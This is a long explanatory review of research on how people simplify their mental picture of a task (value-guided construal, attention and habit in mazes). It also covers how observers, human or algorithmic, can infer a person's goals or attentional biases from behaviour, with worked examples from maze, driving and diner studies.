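Attention can distort a construal within a single maze. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues reanalysed the awareness ratings from the first two maze experiments of 2022 and tested another 35 people in a laboratory. The new participants had six seconds to study each maze while keeping their eyes on its centre, then solved it from memory. An eye tracker confirmed that they mostly kept their eyes on the centre, so they weren't more aware of some obstacles just because they had looked at them for longer.

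For each obstacle, the researchers ranked the other obstacles by distance and tested how well a person's awareness of them predicted awareness of that obstacle. In the first dataset, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest obstacles and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. People who noticed an obstacle tended to notice what was beside it and miss what was far away. Clusters of useful obstacles could produce the same pattern without attention spilling over from one obstacle to the next, so the researchers removed the part of people's awareness that value-guided construal could predict. The effect of nearness remained.

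The maze's overall layout also mattered. In all three datasets, people's awareness was closer to the theory's predictions when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, left or right. The researchers think people can fairly easily focus on one side of what they see and filter out the other. But in three of the twelve laboratory mazes designed this way, participants on average paid more attention to the wrong side.

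To add the effect of nearness to value-guided construal, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues start with its predicted probability P that an obstacle is in the construal, and average it with the probabilities of the obstacle's neighbours:

P′ = ½ P + ½ (mean P of all obstacles within three squares)

An obstacle with no neighbours keeps its original P. Suppose the player needs to know about an obstacle (P = 1) whose only neighbour is useless (P = 0). Both get a probability of 0.5, so this "spotlight" model predicts that she will be equally aware of the two.

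The spotlight model fitted the ratings better than the original in all three datasets, by 85, 203 and 71 on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit similar to the AIC. In the laboratory data, all of the improvement came from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides, where the model did better than the original by 162. It did worse by 42 in the one-sided mazes. Blurring the predictions seems to help only when people have to divide their attention.

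In comments that *eLife* published with the study, one reviewer thought it psychologically implausible that people would first form the best construal and then corrupt it, as the calculation does. The researchers replied that building the bias into the choice of construal would be a separate project. They suspect that attention narrows down the obstacles before a person starts to plan in detail. Recordings of brain activity during planning could test this by showing when the relevant obstacles start to stand out from the rest.

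Another reviewer suggested that attention might instead spread along the route as people trace it in their minds. The researchers couldn't rule out that this happens as well, but it doesn't explain why participants were often aware of obstacles far from the route.

The reviewers also questioned whether these departures from the theory do any harm. Participants solved 95% of the laboratory mazes in under 20 seconds without straying far from the best route. They were faster on trials where their awareness matched value-guided construal less well. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that other influences on speed, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, may explain it.

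Keeping a useless obstacle in mind rarely changes a player's route, so it is unlikely to mislead an observer about her goal. The habit of ignoring notches is more likely to mislead the observer because it changes the route.

### How much people differ

Spillover from neighbouring obstacles varied a good deal between people, and a few showed almost none. People with more spillover also had sparser pictures of the maze, meaning they reported being very aware of some obstacles and hardly aware of others. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the three datasets.

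People also differed in how strongly they favoured one side of the maze. Those who favoured one side more strongly when the relevant obstacles were on one side tended to do the same when they were on both (a correlation of 0.88). Some of this consistency may come from how people use rating scales, since a person who tends to give extreme answers will look more one-sided in every maze. When reviewers asked for better evidence than self-reports, the researchers showed that awareness ratings in the 2022 experiments correlated at 0.86 with how accurately people remembered the obstacles. This supports using the ratings to measure which obstacles people notice, but it doesn't show how comparable one person's ratings are with another's.

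The best evidence that these differences matter comes from predicting new behaviour. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues used the one-sided mazes to estimate the width of each person's spotlight, then predicted that person's awareness in the other mazes. Using individual widths improved the BIC by 1,487 over using one width for everyone, a far larger gain than the shared spotlight had brought over the original theory. The researchers advise caution because they had few trials per person, and they couldn't estimate a width for seven of the 35 participants. Even so, an observer who corrected for the average person's attention would probably still be wrong about many individuals.

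### Pictures that change during planning

These findings come from comparing people with a standard that ignores the work of finding a good construal. Chen and colleagues included that work when they compared several planning methods in 40 randomly generated mazes. They scored each method by the length of its route, the number of obstacles it represented and the amount of searching it did.

Their just-in-time method, which adds an obstacle only when an imagined walk runs into it, scored best under most assumptions about how much effort searching and remembering take. Value-guided construal scored best only when searching took no effort and keeping obstacles in mind took little. Keeping every obstacle in mind was best when searching took a lot of effort and remembering took little, probably because the just-in-time planner has to search again whenever it meets an obstacle. Once this effort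 is counted, a person whose construal isn't the best possible may still be planning sensibly.

The just-in-time method also plans with fewer obstacles on average, because it leaves out blockages on routes it never tries. In a ball-drop experiment with 220 people, its predictions correlated with what people remembered even after controlling for value-guided construal (a partial correlation of 0.49). The partial correlation for value-guided construal, controlling for the just-in-time method, was only 0.08.

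People may instead search selectively through a complete picture. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022) describes people as searching through possible sequences of actions with limited effort. In a mouse-tracking task, people adapted their search to the environment. The search programs Ho and colleagues tested on the 2022 mazes predicted people's awareness poorly, but those programs didn't adapt in this way, so a more flexible search might predict it better.

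The results from the notch mazes are harder to explain by search alone. Someone who has the complete maze in mind and starts a fresh search each time should find a useful notch regardless of which mazes she solved before. Search could explain the effect of training if people also learned which moves to try first, but that learned preference would itself be a habit.

The just-in-time model has a similar gap, because it starts every maze with an almost empty picture and carries nothing over from the last one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people already know things about familiar places, such as which landmarks to use when crossing their home town, and suggest combining their method with construals learned in advance. Most of the behaviour that an observer might want to infer values from happens in familiar places, where old construals are likely to have the most influence.

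### Adding habit to the observer's model

A simple way to represent habit is to subtract a switching cost k from the value of any construal that differs in kind from the one the person used last:

P(c) ∝ exp((U(π_c) − |c| − k × switch(c)) / α)

The term switch(c) is 1 if she would have to change her kind of picture and 0 if not. The same formula could account for attention by giving a smaller penalty to elements close to others she already has in mind. That would build the bias into her choice of construal, as the *eLife* reviewer wanted.

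Suppose a commuter has walked round an office building for years. Last month its owners opened the lobby to the public, and she has read the sign announcing this. Going through the lobby would save her the equivalent of four steps, keeping it in mind takes effort equivalent to one step, and α is 1. An observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that she dislikes the lobby enough never to use it. Otherwise, she goes through it whenever her construal includes it. One morning she walks round the building.

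| Switching cost the observer assumes | Chance she walks round if she doesn't mind the lobby | Chance she dislikes the lobby, given that she walked round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 70% |
| 1 | 12% | 48% |
| 4 | 73% | 13% |

An observer who assumes she uses the best construal uses the first row and concludes that she probably dislikes the lobby. If her switching cost is really 4, the observer can infer very little about her taste from her walk. A newcomer to the city has no old picture to give up, so the first row would be right for him even if his values and dislike of mental effort were the same as hers. To interpret the same walk by two people, the observer needs to know what each was used to and how readily each changes a habit of thought.

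## Inferring a walker's goals when she may not know a shortcut

An observer rarely knows in advance what a person is used to or has noticed. Watching her in several places may reveal it, because someone who has missed a shortcut acts differently where the shortcut matters than where it doesn't. Rane and colleagues ran the most direct study so far of whether an observer can infer a person's values and her simplified picture together. They simulated people walking through mazes, so they knew what each walker wanted and what she had missed, and then had two computer programs and 100 human participants try to infer both from the walkers' paths.

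### Inferring rewards alone, or rewards and dynamics together

Both programs apply Bayesian inference to a walker's path. The joint observer infers her reward function R and her internal dynamics T̃ at the same time. Rane and colleagues call this the *inverse construal problem*:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(R, T̃) × Π π(a | s, R, T̃)

The reward-only observer uses the same formula with the true dynamics T, so R is its only unknown. For both observers, π is the noisy-rational probability of each move, multiplied over the whole path. (Rane and colleagues use β for the weight on randomness in her policy, so a higher β makes their walker less reliable, the reverse of its meaning here.)

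The joint observer infers what she values by adding up, for each reward function, the probabilities of all the combinations that include it. If it were certain from the start that T̃ equals T, it would reach the same answer as the reward-only observer. The reward-only observer in effect makes this assumption, so no path she takes can lead it to infer that she doesn't know the shortcut.

A wrong inference about the walker's goals can do harm well beyond the maze. One reason to infer a person's reward function, instead of copying what she does, is to predict what she will do somewhere new. Rane and colleagues give the example of someone who avoids spinach at home and will probably avoid it in a restaurant too. If an observer concludes that she dislikes spinach when she avoided it at home for some other reason, the observer will make the same mistake in every restaurant.

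### A bakery behind unlocked buildings

The story behind the mazes is a larger version of the café example. Alice would walk any distance to a family-run bakery for its coffee and her favourite pastry if she thought she could get in. But the only way into its courtyard is through buildings she doesn't know are unlocked, so she queues and overpays for a decent coffee at a fast-food restaurant.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Alice could cut through the buildings if only she "knew" they were unlocked. In the version that Rane and colleagues published in 2024 in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's conference, the word is "noticed". The formula treats not knowing and not noticing alike, so the study can't distinguish them.

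Rane and colleagues quote a general limit on how much an observer can lose by getting the dynamics wrong, but that limit doesn't show whether any loss occurs. To find out, they turned the story into mazes like the ones Ho, Cohen and Griffiths had used to study habit. The two goals, the bakery and the restaurant, are a pink square and a yellow square. Three-by-three blocks of squares lie between the walker and the goals. The dark blue squares in a block stop her, as a locked building would, and the light blue notches let her through.

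A walker either sees the notches or treats every block as solid, and she prefers either pink or yellow. Each of the four resulting walkers walked through three mazes, giving twelve paths.

### One visit to pink, two to yellow

The hard case is the walker who prefers pink but misses the notches. In one maze, she reaches the pink goal by going round the blocks. In the other two, the blocks enclose the pink goal and the notches are the only way in, so she thinks yellow is the only goal she can reach and goes there.

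The reward-only observer assumes she saw the notches, so it interprets her paths as turning down pink twice. Distance can't explain those choices either, since Rane and colleagues describe the enclosed pink goal as the nearer one. In their simulation, this observer confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly concluded that she preferred pink.

A simplified calculation shows why they disagree. It ignores the walker's exact route and counts only the goal she reaches. As in the coffee example, suppose she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both goals. If she thinks she can reach only one, she always goes there. The table gives the probability of each choice she made.

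| Walker | Pink in the open maze | Yellow in one enclosed maze | Yellow in the other | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, sees notches | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, sees notches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, misses notches | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, misses notches | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The reward-only observer considers only the walkers who see the notches. Starting from even odds, it ends up 90% sure that she prefers yellow and treats her visit to pink as a slip. The joint observer considers all four walkers. Starting with all four equally likely, it ends up 83% sure that she prefers pink and 92% sure that she misses the notches.

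The reward-only observer would have done better with less evidence. After the open maze alone, both observers assign a 90% probability to her preferring pink. The reward-only observer's figure drops to 50% after one enclosed maze and 10% after a second, and a third would bring it down to about 1%. The joint observer's figure stays between 83% and 84% after each enclosed maze, because each extra visit to yellow mostly raises the probability it assigns to her not seeing the way in.

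The joint observer still needs the open maze to infer that the walker prefers pink. It is the only maze where she believes she has a choice, and she chooses pink. A walker who misses the notches goes to yellow in the enclosed mazes whatever she prefers, so her routes there reveal nothing about her preference. Without the open maze, the joint observer would give only a 36% chance that she prefers pink, and no number of enclosed mazes could raise that above 50%.

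The observers disagree more sharply if they assume that walkers are more reliable. At 99% reliability instead of 90%, the reward-only observer is 99% sure of yellow and the joint observer is 98% sure of pink. A reward-only observer could instead estimate the walker's reliability from the same three choices. The best fit is a walker who prefers yellow and picks it two times in three, which would make the observer only 67% sure of yellow. As in the earlier research on β, estimating reliability makes the observer less confident, but here the observer is still wrong.

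At 90% reliability, the joint observer also favours pink even when its prior probability that a walker misses the notches is as low as 8%. It is slightly less certain in easier cases. If a walker goes to yellow in all three mazes, the joint observer assigns a 94% probability to her preferring yellow, compared with 99.9% for the reward-only observer. In the full simulations, the two observers did about equally well with walkers who saw the notches.

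Those simulations used every step of the path, which gives the joint observer more evidence. Both walkers who prefer yellow always end at yellow, but the one who sees the notches takes shortcuts through them, while the other goes around. Unlike a useless obstacle that a player leaves out, a missed shortcut can show in a walker's route because it makes the route longer.

### What 100 people concluded

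Rane and colleagues showed 100 people animated replays of the same twelve paths. After watching a walker go through all three mazes, participants answered true-or-false questions about whether she had realised she could walk through notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow.

| Walker | Goals she reached | People who got her preference right |
|---|---|---|
| Sees notches, prefers pink | Pink three times | 99% |
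| Misses notches, prefers pink | Pink once, yellow twice | 70% |
| Sees notches, prefers yellow | Yellow three times | 98% |
| Misses notches, prefers yellow | Yellow three times | 98% |

Only the hard case tests whether people thought about what the walkers had noticed, because anyone who simply counted visits would have got the three high-scoring walkers right. In the hard case, 70% of people correctly thought the walker preferred pink, well above the 50% that guessing would produce (p = 0.00004). Only 2% thought the same of the other walker who missed the notches, so people clearly distinguished the two. Since these two walkers differ mainly in the open maze, most participants must have given that one visit to pink a lot of weight.

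It is harder to say how many of them reasoned as the joint observer does. The share would be 70% if everyone else counted visits, but only 40% if everyone else guessed, because half of the guessers would also have been right. The open maze also seems to have come first, so a participant who went by first impressions would have answered correctly without thinking about notches.

Participants had a lot of help. The instructions explained that notches can be hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that a walker always picks her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it. Participants could therefore solve the hard case with a short deduction. A walker who always picks her favourite and sees the notches would never switch goals, so this one must have missed them, and her choice in the open maze reveals her preference. The question about notches was another hint.

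Rane and colleagues found that most people can take a walker's ignorance into account once they are told about it, though three in ten still got the puzzle wrong. They conclude that people are highly adept at this kind of reasoning, but their study doesn't show how often people would think of ignorance without being told.

### What the correlations add

Rane and colleagues also correlated the programs' inferences about preferences with the participants' answers. The correlation was 0.970 (p = 0.029) for the joint observer and 0.757 (p = 0.242) for the reward-only observer. Each correlation is based on only four data points, one per walker, so these figures give only a rough comparison of human and machine judgment.

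Both figures can be worked out from the percentages in the table. On a scale from −1 (everyone said yellow) to 1 (everyone said pink), the participants' scores for the four walkers, in table order, are 0.98, 0.40, −0.96 and −0.96. An observer that was certain of the right answer every time would score 1, 1, −1 and −1, which correlates with the participants' scores at 0.970. If it were equally certain but wrong about the hard case, the correlation would be 0.757. These match the published figures to three decimal places, so both programs were probably close to certain about every walker.

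The whole difference between the two correlations therefore comes from the hard case, where the joint observer matched the majority of participants and the reward-only observer didn't. The higher correlation isn't evidence that people weigh the possibilities as the joint observer does, because the joint observer put almost all its probability on one answer in a case where participants split 70 to 30. Even that split doesn't show how sure anyone was, since someone who is 60% sure gives the same true-or-false answer as someone who is 100% sure.

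### An observer that knew what to look for

The joint observer chose between two pictures of the maze, the same two that the simulated walkers used. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a model as simple as theirs would clearly not be enough there. They present the study as showing that the problem exists, and the hard case does show that. The study is weaker evidence that joint inference would solve the problem for real people.

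Even in these mazes, the observer's conclusion depends on whether it assumes that ignorance carries over from one maze to the next. The calculation above assumed that a walker who misses the notches in one maze misses them in all. If she instead had a fresh 50% chance of seeing them in each maze, she would be less likely to miss them twice, and the joint observer's confidence in pink would fall from 83% to 75%. With eight enclosed mazes instead of two, it would be 90% sure of yellow, whereas under the original assumption it would still be 86% sure of pink. The habits that Ho, Cohen and Griffiths found support the original assumption, at least when the mazes come one after another.

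Value-guided construal makes the hard case somewhat less likely. A walker who wants an enclosed pink goal has much more to gain from the notches than one who wants yellow, so if people choose useful pictures, she should see them more often. If 80% of walkers who prefer pink see the notches and only 50% of the others do, the 83% falls to 67%. A walker who strongly prefers pink and always uses the best construal would never miss the notches in these mazes, since they are her only way to that goal, so the hard case requires habit or a walker who really doesn't know about them.

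The observers also considered only two preferences. Someone who sees the notches but dislikes cutting through other people's buildings would reach the same three goals as the walker in the hard case, and the joint observer would infer that she doesn't know about the notches. A reward-only observer that could consider such a dislike would correctly infer that the walker in the hard case prefers pink, but it would also predict that she would keep avoiding the notches after someone pointed them out.

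Rane and colleagues list everyday situations where the same mistake could happen. When a driver starts to merge into a car in her blind spot, an intelligent braking system should not conclude that she wants to hit it. A person doesn't apply for government support she is eligible for, perhaps because she has never heard of it. A shopper pays more than she needs to because she doesn't know about a cheaper product.

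The driver is the easiest of these to interpret. Almost nobody wants to hit another car, so the observer's initial beliefs about her values are enough. Support payments and shopping are harder, because some people dislike taking government money and some prefer the expensive brand. In those cases, the observer needs a situation like the open maze, where the person clearly knows about both options. One example would be a programme that paid eligible people automatically unless they declined.

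### Later work by the same researchers

In the position paper *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues extended the argument to AI in general. They reviewed how people and machines learn concepts, and argued that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. Rane's other machine-learning papers up to 2025, listed on ML Anthology's *Rane, Sunayana* page, are mostly about evaluating AI models, how models represent the world, and legal standards for AI.

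The 2023 paper included plans for tests in more varied settings and for methods that could handle more possible rewards and construals. A CV that Ho updated in 2026 lists no later paper on inferring rewards and construals together. He and another group of colleagues instead worked on half of the problem in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, where the observer already knows the reward function and infers only what the person tends to ignore. They mention inferring rewards and attention together as a possible extension.

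## Inferring what a driver ignores on an icy road

The observer in the bakery mazes had only one possible oversight to consider, but a driver on a real road can overlook any number of things. An observer who also had to infer her values would face too many unknowns. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues therefore assume that her values are known.

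### A plan built from some of the objects

The driver's construal is a set C of objects, such as parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. She drives as a good driver would if those were the only objects on the road. In the 2022 mazes, a construal changed only the dynamics, but here leaving an object out of the construal also removes its penalty. A driver who overlooks a cone expects neither the bump nor the loss of points from hitting it. Her values haven't changed, because she would still mind hitting the cone if she thought of it.

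Banerjee and colleagues score each construal as in the maze experiments and add a term for habits of attention. They suggest that someone with long experience of driving in North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while a driver from southern California may tend to ignore it. The probability that a driver uses construal C is then

P(C | λ) ∝ exp(V(π_C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

Here V(π_C) is the reward her plan really earns, |C| is the number of objects in the construal, nᵢ(C) is how many of them are of type i, and λᵢ is her *bias weight* for that type. A negative weight on ice means she leaves ice out more often than its usefulness would justify. She picks one construal at the start of a trip and keeps it to the end.

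The researchers first tried this on a small grid called DrivingWorld. The driver loses 1 point for each move forward, whether the car advances one square or two, and 2 points for each diagonal move. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. Hitting a cone loses the driver 10 points, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but a car that drives onto it has a 0.4 chance of sliding left or right.

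Suppose a patch of ice has a cone on each side. Before counting any points lost to the cones, steering round the ice loses 2 points more than driving straight over it. The driver has noticed the cones but may not have noticed the ice. If she misses it, she drives over it and loses an average of 4 points to the cones. Noticing the ice would save her 2 points, less 1 for keeping another object in mind, for a net gain of 1. Without any bias, the odds that she notices it are therefore e to 1, a probability of about 73%.

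If parked cars replace the cones, she loses 100 points when she slides, and she also misses out on the 100 she would have earned at the goal. She then loses about 80 points on average if she doesn't notice the ice, so noticing it saves her about 78.

| Weight on ice | Notices ice between cones | Notices ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| −10 | 0.01% | Nearly 100% |
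| −100 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

The drivers in the paper's illustration behave much like this. The driver with a weight of −10 crosses the first of two icy patches but avoids the second, while the driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

### Recovering the weights from trips

The observer sees where the car went but not which construal the driver used, so the likelihood of a trip has to cover every construal she might have had:

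P(trip | λ) = Σ P(C | λ) × Π π_C(a | s)

The product is the probability of her moves under one construal's plan. The observer multiplies it by the probability that a driver with bias weights λ would use that construal, then adds up the results for all the construals. He estimates λ by finding the weights that make all the observed trips most probable.

To test the method, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenarios. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well across a range of values, but recovered the weight for parked cars less well.

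When an object is dangerous, the usefulness of noticing it outweighs a driver's bias against noticing it. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone in her way and 2 for avoiding it, so a weight of −7 on cones is enough to make her miss it half the time. If she misses a parked car in her way, she loses about 200 points. She would overlook that car only if her weight on parked cars were near −200, and no simulated driver had a weight below −50. She could easily overlook parked cars that aren't in her way, but her driving would look the same if she did. Almost any weight on parked cars in the tested range therefore produces the same trips.

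The same arithmetic limits what an observer can learn about the other weights. A driver with a weight of 5 already notices the ice between the cones more than 99% of the time, so her trips there look just like those of a driver with a weight of 50. The observer can estimate a weight precisely only if some scenario has stakes that roughly balance it.

The biases that are hardest to detect rarely affect driving, but only if a driver's attention already responds to the true danger. If a driver doesn't know that wet-looking tarmac can be ice, her attention doesn't respond to that danger, and she would cross the patch between the parked cars too. The formula could account for her only with a weight below about −77, which would make ignorance look like an extreme habit of inattention.

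### A bonus for driving on ice

An observer who assumes that the driver sees everything could still try to explain her trips by supposing she likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in one DrivingWorld scenario that they chose for the purpose. They generated 100 trips by a driver with weights of −10 on ice, 10 on cones and 0 on parked cars, then fitted the trips using inverse reinforcement learning.

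The IRL observer was given the driver's true rewards, which made the task easier. It could add a bonus for driving on any ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust β, how steeply the driver discounts later rewards, and a separate rate of completely random moves.

Even the IRL observer's best fit missed much of the pattern. The real driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes never reached the goal. Attention-aware inverse planning fitted the trips better, but it was bound to, because the researchers had generated them with the same model. The IRL observer's poor fit is more informative, because it had so many adjustments available.

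The two patches had to have the same bonuses, so the observer couldn't make one more attractive than the other. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that sometimes no sensible reward function captures the behaviour of a driver with limited attention. Whether they are right depends on which reward functions count as sensible.

### What a freer reward could imitate

With no restrictions on the reward, an observer can make almost any fixed way of driving look noisy-rational. Skalse and Abate note that if a policy gives every action some probability, those probabilities always fit the noisy-rational formula for some reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that work. They use the version of the noisy-rational model in which Q allows for influences still to come. The simplest of their solutions is the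 logarithm of the policy itself:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s)

Suppose a driver crosses an icy corner on 30% of her trips and goes round it on the other 70%. With β at 1, crossing gets a reward of log 0.3, or about −1.2, and going round gets log 0.7, or about −0.36. Under this reward the future is worth exactly 0 from every state, so Q is the same as R. Putting these numbers into the noisy-rational formula gives back 30% and 70%. (If Q instead assumes perfect choices from then on, the observer also has to subtract the log probability of the most common action in each state.)

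This reward only records what the driver did. If the city salted the corner and the ice melted, the reward would still predict that she goes round on 70% of her trips, because the future remains worth 0 whatever happens to the road. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, note that fitting a highly flexible reward amounts to imitation and loses the advantages of assuming noisy rationality. Anyone who wants to predict how she will drive elsewhere therefore has good reason to restrict the reward, as Banerjee and colleagues did. Their comparison is a fair warning about IRL as people would want to use it, but it doesn't rule out that some reward function could have fitted those trips.

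A driver who keeps one construal for a whole trip can still behave in a way that no reward function can reproduce. The formula for the log reward applies only to a single policy, with fixed probabilities for each state. Her behaviour is a mixture of policies, because she draws a new construal for each trip and follows the policy that goes with it.

Suppose each trip takes her twice round the same block, past one patch of ice. She overlooks the ice on half of her trips, and on those trips she crosses it on 95% of passes. On trips when she notices it, she crosses it on 5% of passes. Over many trips, this averages out to half of all passes. A noisy-rational driver with the right reward could match that figure, but that driver's decision on the second lap wouldn't depend on what she did on the first.

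| Driver | Crosses on both laps | Crosses on one lap | Crosses on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one construal per trip | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Noisy-rational, same average | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Laidlaw and Dragan show why a different reward can't remove this discrepancy. Under the noisy-rational model, once the observer knows the reward and where the driver is, the driver's earlier actions don't further help predict what she will do next.

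Such a driver has a close substitute without a memory. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman prove that for almost any policy with a memory, there is a memoryless one that takes each action in each state equally often on average. Their result also covers someone who picks a policy at random at the start of each trip. The original policy and its memoryless counterpart can still differ in which actions occur together on the same trip. In one of their examples, a policy repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. Its memoryless counterpart repeats the action just as often on average, but its trips vary in length.

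Their theorem implies that a flexible enough reward could match both how often the driver crosses each patch and how often she reaches the goal, because both are averages over trips. The match would be exact, or as close as the observer likes if there are some actions the driver never takes. The failures that Banerjee and colleagues describe in DrivingWorld therefore seem to come from the IRL observer's restricted reward, not from the driver's fixed construal.

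DrivingWorld is also poorly suited to detecting the effects of a fixed construal, because the car only moves forward and meets each patch once. Overlooking one patch needn't make the driver more likely to overlook the next, since the model adds up the bias for each object separately. A fixed construal produces behavior that no reward can reproduce only when one oversight affects several decisions and the car's position doesn't already reveal the oversight. These conditions should be met more often in traffic, where a driver may have to respond to the same van for half a minute.

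Such a mark would show that something about the driver stays the same throughout a trip, but it needn't be what she has noticed. For example, she might be in a hurry on some days and not on others. Laidlaw and Dragan describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is better. An observer who knows the rewards and assumes noisy rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan propose instead that people choose whole policies, with better ones exponentially more likely, so an observer who has watched the first four days expects route A again. Possible reasons they mention for this consistency include muscle memory and limited computation.

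Laidlaw and Dragan tested this idea on people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Their model predicted the players' actions far better than noisy rationality did, and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more human data. This is good evidence that people's errors persist, though it doesn't explain why. It also suggests that their model would be a stronger baseline to compare with attention-aware inverse planning than those tested so far, because it allows for persistent errors without assuming that the driver overlooked anything.

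### Ten scenes from real traffic

The sum over construals soon requires too much computation outside a small grid. With fifteen vehicles, there are 32,768 construals, and the observer would have to compute a driving plan for each. Banerjee and colleagues reduced the computation in two ways when they moved to ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic.

They first replaced the separate plans with a single driving program that reinforcement learning had already trained to handle many scenes. To find out how someone would drive if she noticed only the van ahead, they deleted every other vehicle from the program's input and let it drive through the full scene. In one highway scene, the program drove almost normally when its input included only the vehicle it had to pass, but when the input included only a vehicle behind it, the program headed straight for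 its goal and crashed.

The researchers also allowed only construals that contain exactly one vehicle, so a scene with fifteen vehicles had fifteen construals. The ten scenes had 166 construals in total. The researchers ran the program 40 times with each construal to estimate how well its plan worked, which took an hour on one graphics processor. Training such a program takes up to a day but is needed only once.

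The researchers simulated 215 drivers whose biases concerned the positions and movements of other vehicles rather than ice and cones. One weight depended on the angle between the driver's heading and the direction of the other vehicle, another on the difference between the two vehicles' headings, and the last on whether the other vehicle was approaching. Each driver made 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes in total. The method recovered the weights reliably and took about three and a half minutes per driver on a laptop. When the researchers varied the amount of driving from 1.5 to 75 minutes, the error levelled off at around 12 minutes.

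Masking the input seems the more useful of the two shortcuts because it would work just as well for construals with several vehicles. With construals restricted to one vehicle, the scaled-up version can't represent the driver Banerjee and colleagues use to introduce their theory. She wants to overtake and has to keep two cars in mind, the one ahead and one in the passing lane. The scaled-up version also doesn't test how drivers trade usefulness against simplicity, because every construal has the same size and the penalty for each object cancels out.

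### From simulated drivers to real ones

The method recovered the biases of simulated drivers in recorded traffic. The Waymo recordings don't include drivers' actions, so the researchers used their program to generate the trips while the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths. In both recovery tests, the observer used the same model that had produced the behaviour. The successful recovery shows that the trips contain enough information to estimate the weights if people choose what to notice as the model assumes.

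Real drivers probably don't keep one construal for a whole trip. Banerjee and colleagues name this as a limitation and give the example of an object that suddenly appears. The maze results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that people add obstacles to their picture as they encounter them. The more often a driver updates her construal, the less her actions depend on one another within a trip, and the easier it is to find a reward function that reproduces her behavior. The observer also has to list the possible biases in advance, so he can't discover one he hasn't thought of.

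Assuming the rewards are known may be the most serious limitation for anyone who wants to learn about values. Suppose a driver crosses the ice between the cones on half of her trips. If she loses 10 points for hitting a cone, her weight on ice is −1. An observer who thinks she loses 20 points would expect her to gain more from noticing the ice, and would put her weight at −5. He would mistake her relative indifference to cones for a habit of ignoring ice, which is the reverse of the error in the bakery mazes.

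Banerjee and colleagues call a test on human behaviour an important next step, but no test of their method on human drivers seems to have been published. The closest study, *Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (*Human Factors*, 2026), uses a different method. Researchers recorded the glances, speed and pupil size of 18 people in a driving simulator. They used these data to infer when each person was distracted and how much that person valued a secondary task, such as using an in-car system, compared with driving safely.

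The method detected distraction better than an established rule based on two-second glances. Some drivers were very cautious, while others gave more weight to the secondary task even when highly distracted. Texas A&M Engineering's *Why focus changes when it matters most* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, calls these differences stable and measurable.

That study treats inattention as evidence of what drivers value, whereas attention-aware inverse planning treats their values as given and attributes inattention to bias. A driver who keeps looking at the screen because she underestimates the danger would fit both accounts. An observer using the first would conclude that she cares less about safety, while one using the second would conclude that she tends to overlook the road. Eye-tracking can show where she looked, which the car's path can't, but not how dangerous she thought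 it was to look away.

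## Game players and diners with false beliefs

A driver may also slide on ice that she has noticed, because she believes her tyres will grip. Higher stakes can lead her to notice what she overlooked, but a false belief stays with her on every trip, whatever her goal, until something corrects it. Older research on inferring values from misinformed people mostly assumes that their mistakes come from false beliefs.

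### Diners, donuts and a closed noodle shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated diners who cross a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A diner can go wrong by holding a false belief about which places are open or by giving in to temptation.

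The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and lunch at the café is worth 25. The café is five steps up the main street, with a donut store on the way, three steps up. Another donut store is two steps away down a side street. At the start, the nearer donut counts for 10/3, or 3.3, and the café for 25/6, or 4.2, so the diner sets out for the café. When she reaches the donut store on the main street, the donut counts for its full 10 and the café, still two steps away, counts for only 8.3, so she goes into the donut store.

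Evans and colleagues call a diner *naive* if she doesn't foresee this change of heart. A *sophisticated* diner foresees it and takes a back street to the café if the detour is short.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality can explain the naive diner's walk only as carelessness, because someone who wanted a donut all along would have gone to the nearer store. An observer who allows for temptation can conclude, given these distances and this k, that she values the café between two and three times as much as a donut. If she valued it less, she would not have set out for it, and if she valued it more, she would have walked past the donuts.

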